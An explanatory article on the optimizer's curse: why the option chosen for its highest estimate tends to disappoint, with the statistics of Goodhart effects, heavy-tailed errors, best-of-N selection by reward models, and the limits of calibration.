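# The optimizer's curse when agents choose actions by predicted safety or value

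## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which the option chosen for its high estimated value turns out, on average, to be worse than its estimate. It occurs even when the estimates are not optimistic on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated. Likewise, a firm that picks the building plan with the lowest estimated cost, or a robot that picks the action with the least predicted harm, should expect more cost or harm than estimated. Decision analysts first described the effect in business planning. It also applies to AI systems, many of which score a large number of possible actions or designs with a learned function and act on the top one.

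*Candidates* are the options an agent can choose from. A *predictor* is a learned or estimated function that gives each candidate a value or a level of harm, such as a model that predicts a house's resale price from its size and location. A *selection rule* is a procedure for choosing a candidate based on those predictions, such as "buy the house with the highest predicted resale price". The optimizer's curse is the expected amount by which the chosen candidate's true value falls short of its estimate because the choice was based on that estimate.

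### Three options worth nothing

The name and the standard example come from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the example and adds a short proof of the general result.

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three candidates that are all worth exactly zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, which means that if the analyst repeated the work many times, the estimates for that candidate would average out to its true value. If the analyst chooses the candidate with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.85. The candidate is still worth zero, so the average disappointment is 0.85. The highest estimate falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight.

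The average disappointment is proportional to the size of the errors. If their standard deviation were 10 million dollars, it would be 8.5 million dollars. It also grows with the number of candidates.

The size of the curse also depends on whether the estimates' errors are independent. Several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, so their errors move together. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good candidates, each of whose estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks a candidate whose estimate is too high. If the errors are perfectly shared, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is correct on average.

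### The general proof

The example uses normal errors and equal true values, but the curse needs neither. Suppose only that every estimate is unbiased. Call the candidate with the highest estimate the *chosen* one, and the candidate with the highest true value the *best* one. They may or may not coincide. Then, on average over the errors:

estimate of the chosen ≥ estimate of the best = true value of the best ≥ true value of the chosen

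The first step holds because the chosen candidate's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate. The middle equality holds because the estimates are unbiased and the errors don't affect which candidate is truly best. The last step holds because no candidate is worth more than the best one. So the chosen candidate's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

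The proof does not assume that the errors are independent or follow a particular distribution. The gap is zero only if the best candidate always has the highest estimate or ties for it. Otherwise, the gap is positive.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the overestimate differently in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how to judge the winning version in a randomized experiment. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. In both derivations, the mistake is to assume that because the estimate for any candidate named in advance is unbiased, the estimate for whichever candidate scores highest is unbiased too.

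### When the options really differ

Three equally good candidates are close to the worst case, because even a skilled estimator can't separate them. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same errors as before. As Δ grows, the best candidate is chosen more often and the disappointment shrinks.

The 2006 paper got the size of this effect wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted the authors, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) traced the problem to an error in the simulation and gave new figures. A selection of them:

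| Separation Δ | Disappointment, 2006 paper | Disappointment, 2007 correction | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is considerably more persistent than the original column implied. At a separation of 1.0, which is one standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the best candidate almost three times in four but still overestimates the value of the chosen candidate by 0.54 on average. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the original column twelve years after the correction.

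The simulation in the 2006 paper probably subtracted the best candidate's true value from the chosen candidate's estimate, when it should have subtracted the chosen candidate's own true value. Berman and colleagues distinguish these two gaps. The optimizer's curse is the gap between the chosen candidate's estimate and its own true value. It exceeds the other gap by the *regret*, the true value lost by failing to pick the best candidate. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22 and the best candidate is worth 1.00, which gives the 2006 paper's figure of 0.22. Adding the regret of about 0.32 gives the corrected figure of 0.54.

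### A poor forecast from a good choice

Picking the highest estimate is still sensible despite the curse. In the same example, at a separation of 1.0, it yields about 0.68 on average, while a random pick yields zero and no rule could average more than 1.00. The analyst's only mistake is expecting 1.22.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that a naive estimate of the payoff will be too optimistic, even though the optimizer is not making bad decisions. Berman and colleagues similarly observe that regret in experiments depends only on which candidate the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. In their simulations, choosing the treatment with the highest raw average gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all.

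The forecast matters for the decision when the agent compares it with something outside the set of candidates, such as a price or a safety limit. Suppose the analyst has to pay 1.00 for the right to choose and act. The expected return of 1.22 exceeds this price, but the true average return is 0.68, so anyone who regularly paid it would lose an average of 0.32 each time. Similarly, an agent may be right to prefer the action with the lowest predicted harm but wrong to conclude that its harm falls below a safety limit. When errors are unequal, the ranking itself is also suspect, since a candidate with a very noisy estimate can come first because of the noise.

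### Where the idea came from

The optimizer's curse was described before it had that name. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) credits Keith Brown with a 1974 version about firms that consider many investment projects and fund a few. The funded projects will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the full set. In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March generalized the point under the name *postdecision surprise* and showed that it affects any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler illustrates it with academic hiring. The more candidates a department interviews, the better its new professor will be, but the more likely that professor is to fall short of the department's expectations.

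Smith and Winkler gave the effect its current name and proposed a Bayesian correction for it. Gelman recounts that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently published a paper on the same bias in 2007. "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" considers an analyst who picks whichever of two actions has the better estimate at each of many branches, then averages the chosen estimates to value the whole tree. Gelman counts three citations of the paper in about twenty years, which he blames partly on its title.

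### The winner's curse in auctions

The optimizer's curse is related to the better-known *winner's curse*, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described in 1971 after looking at the industry's poor returns on drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. When several firms bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, each relies on its own experts' estimate, and the firm with the most optimistic experts tends to win. Thaler distinguishes a severe version, in which the winner pays more than the tract is worth, from a mild one, in which the tract is worth less than the winner's experts thought, and the mild version is closer to the optimizer's curse.

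Thaler reports an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8.00. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

The winner's curse in auctions and the optimizer's curse share the same arithmetic of selection. In an auction, though, many parties estimate the value of a single object and competition among them selects the winning estimate, while the optimizer's curse needs only one agent comparing several objects. The auction also adds a strategic problem. More rivals give a bidder a reason to bid higher to win, and a reason to bid lower because winning is stronger evidence of an overestimate. An agent choosing among its own plans has no rivals whose bids it must anticipate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) similarly attributes the curse to failing to allow for having won, and treats whether bidders lower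 their bids enough as a separate question. Some researchers nevertheless use "winner's curse" for the single-agent effect, including Berman and colleagues, and Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It covers more than the optimizer's curse. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort failures under Goodhart's law into four kinds, two of which require only selection on an imperfect measure, or *proxy*.

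*Regressional* Goodhart is essentially the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, where goal and noise are independent and normally distributed. When a proxy score is above average, the share of the excess that reflects the goal is the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, a candidate that scores 4 points above average has a true value about 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above has a true value about 4 points above. The true value therefore keeps rising with the proxy score, even though the gap between them widens.

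In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relation between measured wind and damage fails in the strongest winds. The relation may also have been too simple from the start, with an error too small to notice in the ordinary range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

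Under extremal Goodhart, harder selection can make the outcome worse in absolute terms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments that selected language-model outputs by a learned score and checked them against a second model that stood in for the truth. As selection got harder, the second model's score first rose and then fell. The paper argues that simple noise cannot produce such a fall, and attributes it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

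The reassuring result for noise depends on how the errors are distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, confirm that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as selection tightens, provided the goal varies more than the error. They then construct a case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, and where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, selecting ever harder on the proxy drives the goal towards its minimum.

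The proof above assumed unbiased estimates. Bastani and colleagues point out that earlier work on the curse generally did the same, treating random noise as the only source of error. A learned model usually has systematic errors too, and an optimizer can select on those just as it selects on noise.

### Words for how far to trust a prediction

Predictions are *calibrated* if, among cases that received the same prediction, the average outcome matches that prediction. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. An estimate is unbiased if, for a given true value, the estimates average out to that value. Calibration instead depends on the average true value of the cases that received the same estimate. Every estimate of the three worthless candidates is unbiased, but candidates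 with an estimate of 1 are worth zero on average, so the estimates are badly calibrated.

A *calibration set* is a set of held-out cases with known outcomes that an analyst uses to measure or correct a predictor's errors. For example, a bank might hold 500 old loans out of training and check how many of those with a predicted default risk of 5% defaulted.

Some methods return a range or set of possible outcomes instead of a single number. *Coverage* is the probability that such a set contains the true outcome. If a courier's delivery windows have 90% coverage, nine parcels in ten arrive within their window. Coverage could still be 95% in the city and 70% in the countryside, if four parcels in five go to the city.

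Data are *exchangeable* if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as with cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck. The estimates of the three worthless candidates are exchangeable when listed in the order the analyst makes them. If the analyst moves the highest estimate to the end of the list, the estimates are no longer exchangeable, because the last one now averages 0.85 and the other two average less than zero.

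## How does the overestimate grow with the amount of search?

If prediction errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every candidate, searching more candidates increases both the overestimate and the true value of the one chosen. If some candidates have much larger errors than others, or if extreme errors are common, searching more candidates can leave the agent no better off than picking at random, or even worse off.

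### Normal errors of equal size

Suppose an agent draws N candidates whose true values are normally distributed with mean zero and variance s². The predictor adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance e² to each true value, so the estimates have variance s² + e². The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution has an average value m_N, which is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. The highest estimate averages √(s² + e²) × m_N.

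By the formula for regressional Goodhart, a share s²/(s² + e²) of that estimate is true value on average. The rest is error. Therefore:

true value of the chosen candidate = s²/√(s² + e²) × m_N

overestimate = e²/√(s² + e²) × m_N

With s = 0, e = 1 and N = 3, the overestimate is 0.85, as it was for the three worthless candidates. *Decision System Engineering* gives an equivalent formula and applies it to choosing among machine-learning models by their validation scores. When s = e = 1, the averages are:

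| Candidates (N) | Highest estimate | True value of the chosen | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

As the agent considers more actions, the one it chooses is better on average, but the agent also overestimates that action's value by more. Both effects grow slowly, because m_N grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N.

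Improving the predictor helps more than searching less. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, a search over 1,000 candidates has an overestimate of 0.72, about the same as a search over four candidates with e at 1. The true value of the candidate chosen from the 1,000 also rises, from 2.29 to 2.90.

Averaging several predictors reduces the error, but only the part they don't share. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of a leaderboard on which other models judge 20 equally good AI models. A single judge overstates the winner's quality by 2.09 (in log-odds, the paper's scale for quality). Averaging ten judges reduces this to 0.66 if their tastes are uncorrelated, but only to 1.07 if their tastes have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, adding more judges could not bring it below 0.89.

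### When some estimates are noisier than others

Suppose one candidate is worth 1, and its estimate has an error with standard deviation 0.1. Twenty others are worth 0, and their errors have standard deviation 3. The highest of those twenty estimates averages about 5.6. The agent chooses the good candidate only if all twenty estimates are below about 1. Each is below 1 with probability 0.63, so this happens about once in 10,000 tries. The agent expects about 5.6 and almost always gets 0. A random pick would average 1/21, or about 0.05, so choosing the highest estimate is worse than choosing at random.

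A familiar version of this appears in league tables, where small units fill both the top and the bottom. A small school's average test score depends on few pupils, so it is more likely to be extreme.

The damage can persist however many candidates the agent considers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies candidates whose true values lie in a limited range and whose scores have normal errors, with a variance that depends on the true value. It proves that if the variance is largest at one particular true value, the chosen candidate's true value approaches that one as the number of candidates, N, grows, however bad it is. This happens because, at extreme scores, a wider spread of errors matters more than a higher true value.

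Gui and colleagues also simulated this with up to 512 candidates, making the predictor's errors largest for the worst candidates. In four of six settings, the average true value peaked somewhere between 4 and 32 candidates and then fell. In the worst of these four, it ended below the average of a random pick. In another of the four, it fell even though the predictor gave the better of two candidates the higher score 83% of the time (a rank accuracy of 0.83).

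### Why the tail of the error matters

Suppose a candidate scores 10. It could be worth 1 with an error of 9, or worth 0 with an error of 10. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is strong evidence for the higher value. If instead the probability density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10. At a score of 100, the ratio drops to 1.04, so with these errors a more extreme score is weaker evidence about true value.

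A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an agent that accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold, with error that is independent of true value. Suppose the error has a much heavier tail than true value and meets a slightly stronger version of the heavy-tailed condition. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates then returns to the average of all candidates, so their high scores come almost entirely from error. If instead the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

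"Catastrophic" here means no better than chance. In an earlier 2023 post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Thomas and Kwa explain the word by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses a skill completely but does not become much worse than random. They note that their assumptions, which include independent errors, rule out unlimited harm.

When true values lie in a limited range, Gui and colleagues find four kinds of behaviour:

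| Errors | True value of the chosen candidate as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, equal variance | Rises towards the best possible value |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau below the best possible value |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average of all candidates |
| Normal, with variance largest at one true value | Approaches that true value |

The first three rows assume that errors are independent of true value. In the heavy-tailed case there is a best amount of search, and it can be small. Gui and colleagues calculate it for answers that are right half the time, with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. The best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these numbers.

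A more accurate predictor delays the peak but does not remove it. In a simulation with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the fall after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30.

Heavy tails also undermine *KL divergence*, a common measure of how hard a system has optimized, because scores can become untrustworthy even when it is small. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and developers often penalize it to keep a trained model close to the original. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that for best-of-N it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors make the scores heavy-tailed while true value is light-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score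 with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet gain essentially no true value.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A *reward model* is a predictor that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on human preferences. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The larger was Starling 7B-alpha, and its scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none with a score extreme enough to produce the catastrophic result.

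This is only partly reassuring. The scores could be light-tailed even if the errors are not, though Kwa and colleagues think that unlikely. Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling. Gui and colleagues prove that adding a small share of heavy-tailed errors has little effect until N approaches one over that share, after which those errors eventually dominate. If one answer in a million gets an extreme score, a sample of 16,000 will probably not include one.

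*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported in 2022 that true quality eventually fell as selection increased. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value don't explain this fall, because with such errors more selection should keep improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value.

Kwa and colleagues give an artificial example of how much it matters whether errors are independent of true value. True values are standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for candidates worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Every estimate is unbiased and every error is light-tailed, but the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the selected candidates tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because extreme selection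 still favours the best of the mediocre candidates. Their broader point holds, since the average stops rising, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

### When does best-of-N make answers worse?

In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. An overestimate does not by itself make this choice worse. Wahi points out that a reward model that overestimates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The quality of the returned answer depends on how true quality varies with rank.

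*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) analyses this using each answer's percentile u among the scores, scaled from 0 to 1. The chosen answer's percentile has probability density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. With N = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time.

In one of their examples, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward of the answer chosen from N is proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)). On a scale where the best answer is worth 1, a single random answer averages 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 answers and is back to 0.19 by 156 answers. Pessimistic versions of best-of-N aim to prevent this fall. A similar fall can happen when planners search a learned model of the world.

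Khalaf and colleagues call such a fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem allows four outcomes as N grows. True reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on whether true reward increases or decreases with score at each end of the range.

The theorem is also too broad. It is meant to show that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, but this has a simple counterexample. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of predicted score are right, answers in the top 0.1% are right, and all others are wrong. The chosen answer is right 40% of the time with N = 1, 60% with N = 4, 5% with N = 50 and 99% with N = 5,000, so accuracy rises, falls and then rises again.

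Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, using the curve that gives the average true reward at each percentile of score. As N grows, the true reward of the chosen answer can switch between rising and falling no more often than this curve does, and it can fall only if the curve falls somewhere. This is because an extra answer changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. The part of the curve around the percentile N/(N + 1) therefore matters most for the next answer.

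### Experiments with reward models

Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They then applied best-of-N to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as N grew. This pattern was more pronounced when they corrupted 25% of the training labels and when they used smaller training sets. In other runs true reward fell from the start, and in a few it was flat or falling at first and rose later. Because the true reward also came from a reward model, the small models' scores may diverge differently from human judgement.

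Gui and colleagues used four reward models to score 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline as N increased. When they were given only the answer, accuracy with one of them, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at N = 4 on the harder set and fell 6 percentage points by N = 256. Most of that loss disappeared when the question was replaced with a placeholder, so the unusual input format may have caused part of it.

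They also examined 13 reward models on five tasks in a public dataset with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 model-task pairs, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of these, with Eurus-7B, where it peaked at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32. In three others, accuracy clearly fell from the start, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The wrong programs with top scores tended to look polished. They were longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation.

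Gui and colleagues then asked whether accuracy among the top-scoring answers could predict where a limit on N would help. They measured this accuracy on half the questions and tested the limit on the other half. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. Using top-score accuracy to tell a test where the limit helped from one where it did not gave the right answer 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for ordinary rank accuracy. That difference could be due to chance.

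The two measures agreed because the six failing reward models were poor at judging code in general. Their rank accuracies ranged from 0.39 to 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. No reward model in this dataset showed the more worrying pattern of ranking most answers well but failing at the very top. But with only 32 answers per question, the experiment could hardly have detected a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores. Such a fault would matter to a system that picks the best of 1,000 answers.

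## Why can a well-calibrated predictor be wrong about the options it ranks highest?

A calibration test usually averages a predictor's errors over ordinary cases. An agent that picks the highest-scoring candidate acts on a few unusual cases, where the predictions can be badly wrong with little effect on that average. If the predictor were exactly calibrated at every score, for candidates from the same source the agent uses, picking by score would not cause overestimates. But exact calibration is very hard to confirm, and a good test result is much weaker evidence of accuracy on the top-ranked options than it seems.

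### When calibration is exact

A predictor is *perfectly calibrated* if, for every value it predicts, the average outcome equals that value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of research on measuring calibration, proves that anyone with such a predictor can act on its predictions as if they were the true probabilities. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for lacking one on a wet day. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. Applying the same threshold to a perfectly calibrated forecast gives the lowest average loss of any rule based on the forecast alone.

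A similar argument applies to best-of-N. Suppose the candidates come independently from a source on which the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Best-of-N chooses using only their scores, so if the winning score is 0.8, the winner is a random member of the group that scores 0.8, whose average value is 0.8. The same holds for every other winning score, so the chosen candidate's score is correct on average.

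This is consistent with the earlier proof of disappointment, which assumed that estimates were unbiased rather than calibrated. In the earlier example where true values and errors have equal variance, the highest of 1,000 estimates averages 4.58, while the true value of the chosen candidate averages 2.29. Halving every estimate makes the predictor perfectly calibrated without changing the ranking, so the agent chooses the same candidate but now expects 2.29 on average.

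A predictor that is calibrated across many prompts may not be calibrated on each one, and best-of-N chooses among N answers to a single prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. On an easy prompt, 90% of answers score 0.9, and all of these are right. On a hard prompt, 10% of answers score 0.9, and all of these are wrong. Every other answer scores 0 and is wrong. Across all prompts, exactly 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are right, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But with N = 50, the chosen answer scores 0.9 on nearly every prompt and is right on only about half of them.

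A perfectly calibrated predictor may not be useful. Gopalan and Hu note that always predicting the overall average is perfectly calibrated, but identical predictions cannot rank options.

### What a measured calibration error leaves out

The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. It is the average gap between each predicted value and the mean outcome in cases where the predictor gives that value, weighted by how often it does so. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

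Calibration error is hard to estimate. Predictions can take any value between 0 and 1, so a calibration set may contain only one case for each value, which is too few to estimate an average outcome. Analysts usually group similar predictions into bins, but the result can depend heavily on the bins. Gopalan and Hu describe a population in which half the cases always turn out 0 and half always turn out 1. A predictor that gives 0.5 to every case has a calibration error of zero. If it instead gives 0.499 to the cases that turn out 0 and 0.501 to those that turn out 1, its error is 0.499. An analyst who bins these slightly different predictions can get zero with an odd number of bins and almost 0.5 with an even number.

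Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, conclude that expected calibration error is informative for decisions but that analysts cannot estimate it from data in many practical cases. They propose a measure based on intervals of predictions and show that it is both testable and useful for decisions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure intended to meet both criteria.

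Expected calibration error is an average over ordinary cases, so a large error in a small group barely changes it, even with unlimited data.

### A faulty group at the top

Suppose 0.1% of candidates score 0.99 and are worth 0. All the others score 0.5 and are worth 0.5 on average. The expected calibration error is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001, which looks excellent. The agent's results still get worse as it searches more candidates:

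| Candidates (N) | Chance of choosing a faulty one | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, at least one comes from the faulty group 63% of the time, and the agent then always picks a faulty one.

Gopalan and Hu also report that, if payoffs range from 0 to 1, someone who treats an imperfect predictor as calibrated loses on average at most twice the expected calibration error, compared with the best possible use of the same predictions. That limit is about 0.002 here. It applies to someone who receives ordinary cases one at a time and decides how to respond to each, not to an agent that draws 1,000 cases and acts on the highest-scoring one.

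A calibration set could easily miss the faulty group. A set of 500 cases would contain no faulty candidates 61% of the time. A set of 10,000 would contain about ten, but the gap could still be hard to see in wide bins. If another 5% of candidates scored between 0.90 and 0.98 and were calibrated, a bin from 0.9 to 1 would show an average gap of only 2 percentage points.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of a similar problem, in which forecasts are calibrated by the standard definition but unreliable for extreme events. Those examples involve extreme outcomes, whereas an agent that picks the top candidate is exposed to errors in extreme predictions.

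In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) used a public dataset to train a neural network to predict clicks on advertisements, then examined the 2% of test cases with the highest predicted click rates. Among these cases, predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by 3.2%. Four standard recalibration methods, which adjust scores to match outcomes in held-out data, reduced the excess to between 1.6% and 2.3%.

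Fan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining excess to selection. However, to imitate a platform with many untried advertisements, they had also removed cases from the test set, more often when a second model predicted a high click rate for them. Among cases with the same score from the first model, this tends to remove the better ones, which would cause an overestimate even without selection. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

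### How much selection can multiply a rare error

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. The *likelihood ratio* of an action is how many times more probable it is under a new policy than under the policy that produced the data. If this ratio is at most B for every action, an error that occurs with probability p in the data occurs with probability at most B × p under the new policy. The error's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the actions that lead to it, and each of these grows by at most a factor of B.

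For best-of-N, B is at most N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than this answer, and G the probability that a single draw scores lower. Best-of-N returns the answer if all N draws score no higher but not all score lower, which has probability F^N − G^N. A single draw returns it with probability F − G. Between 0 and 1, the slope of x^N is never more than N, so F^N − G^N is at most N × (F − G).

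The bound is tight when N × p is small. In the table above, it gives 10% for 100 candidates, where the true figure is 9.5%, and 100% for 1,000 candidates, where the true figure is 63%. The likelihood ratio can also be far below N. If a source produces only two answers, each half the time, a policy that always returns the same one doubles that answer's probability.

The bound allows for the worst case, in which every faulty candidate outscores every sound one. In that case, the chance of choosing a faulty candidate from 1,000 is at most 1% only if no more than about one in 100,000 candidates from the source is faulty. To establish this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to inspect about 300,000 random candidates and find no faults.

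### Small average errors and large losses

The likelihood ratio also limits the chosen candidate's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of that error is at most √(B × mean squared error on the source).

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N can lose about this much. It constructs cases in which the chosen answer's true reward falls short of a better policy's by √(N × mean squared error), up to logarithmic factors. The paper's upper bound on the loss has two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows with √N, because more draws also make it more likely that the reward model's errors determine which answer is chosen.

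Huang and colleagues also prove a limit for every method that chooses answers using only samples from the source and an imperfect reward model. The limit depends on how rare the better policy's answers are in the source, measured by their average likelihood ratio, C. For any such method, there is a case in which the loss is at least ¼ × √(C × mean squared error). If the reward model's root mean squared error is 0.01 and C is 2,500, the loss can be at least 0.125, more than twelve times that error.

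Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a related theorem for reinforcement learning, where an agent optimizes its behaviour over many steps. For a fixed data distribution that includes every action in every situation, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any error level chosen in advance, there are data distributions on which a learned reward can meet that level and still produce a high-regret policy when optimized. If the data rarely include a bad action, even a large overestimate of its reward adds little to the average error. The average error that guarantees low regret therefore depends on how rare such actions are in the data.

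### When a policy departs from past decisions

Many decisions rely on records of what other people chose. A hospital may know how its patients fared on the drugs they received, but not how they would have fared on other drugs. Bastani and colleagues study a common way to fill this gap, which they call *model-based evaluation*. An analyst trains a predictor on the records, chooses the action with the highest predicted outcome for each person, and reports the average of those predictions as the new policy's value.

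The *residual* for a person and action is the predicted outcome minus the true average outcome. On average, the model-based estimate of a policy's value equals the policy's true value plus the average residual over the actions the policy chooses. An ordinary accuracy test instead measures errors over the actions in the records. A predictor can pass this test and still have a large average residual under the new policy, because the policy favours actions with high predictions.

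Bastani and colleagues collected the reasons researchers give for trusting such estimates. The predictor may be accurate, stable across samples, and well calibrated, the past decisions may have been random, and the model may be flexible enough to represent the truth. The analyst may also use *sample splitting*, which here means training one predictor to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Two invented examples show that even a combination of these reasons can fail to justify trusting the estimates.

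### A straight line fitted to a bent curve

Suppose an analyst is choosing a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises linearly from 0 at a dose of 0 to a maximum of 1 at a dose of 0.95, then falls linearly to 0 at a dose of 1. The analyst has unlimited data, with doses spread evenly over the range, and uses least squares to fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975, so the predicted benefit is highest at a dose of 1, where it is 0.975 and the true benefit is 0.

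The line fits well overall, with a mean squared error of 0.016, and explains 80% of the variation in benefit. If the peak is at 0.99, the line explains 96% of the variation, but the predicted benefit at a dose of 1 rises to 0.995 while the true benefit is still 0. As the peak moves closer to 1, the mean squared error approaches zero and the overestimate at a dose of 1 approaches the maximum possible benefit.

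Bastani and colleagues describe this predictor as well calibrated because it is accurate, but its error is small only on average. With the peak at 0.95, the expected calibration error is about 0.06, while the error at the highest prediction is 0.975. Perfect calibration would rule out the failure, since each dose has its own predicted value. The likelihood-ratio bound does not help because the new policy always picks one exact dose from a continuous range, so the ratio has no upper limit.

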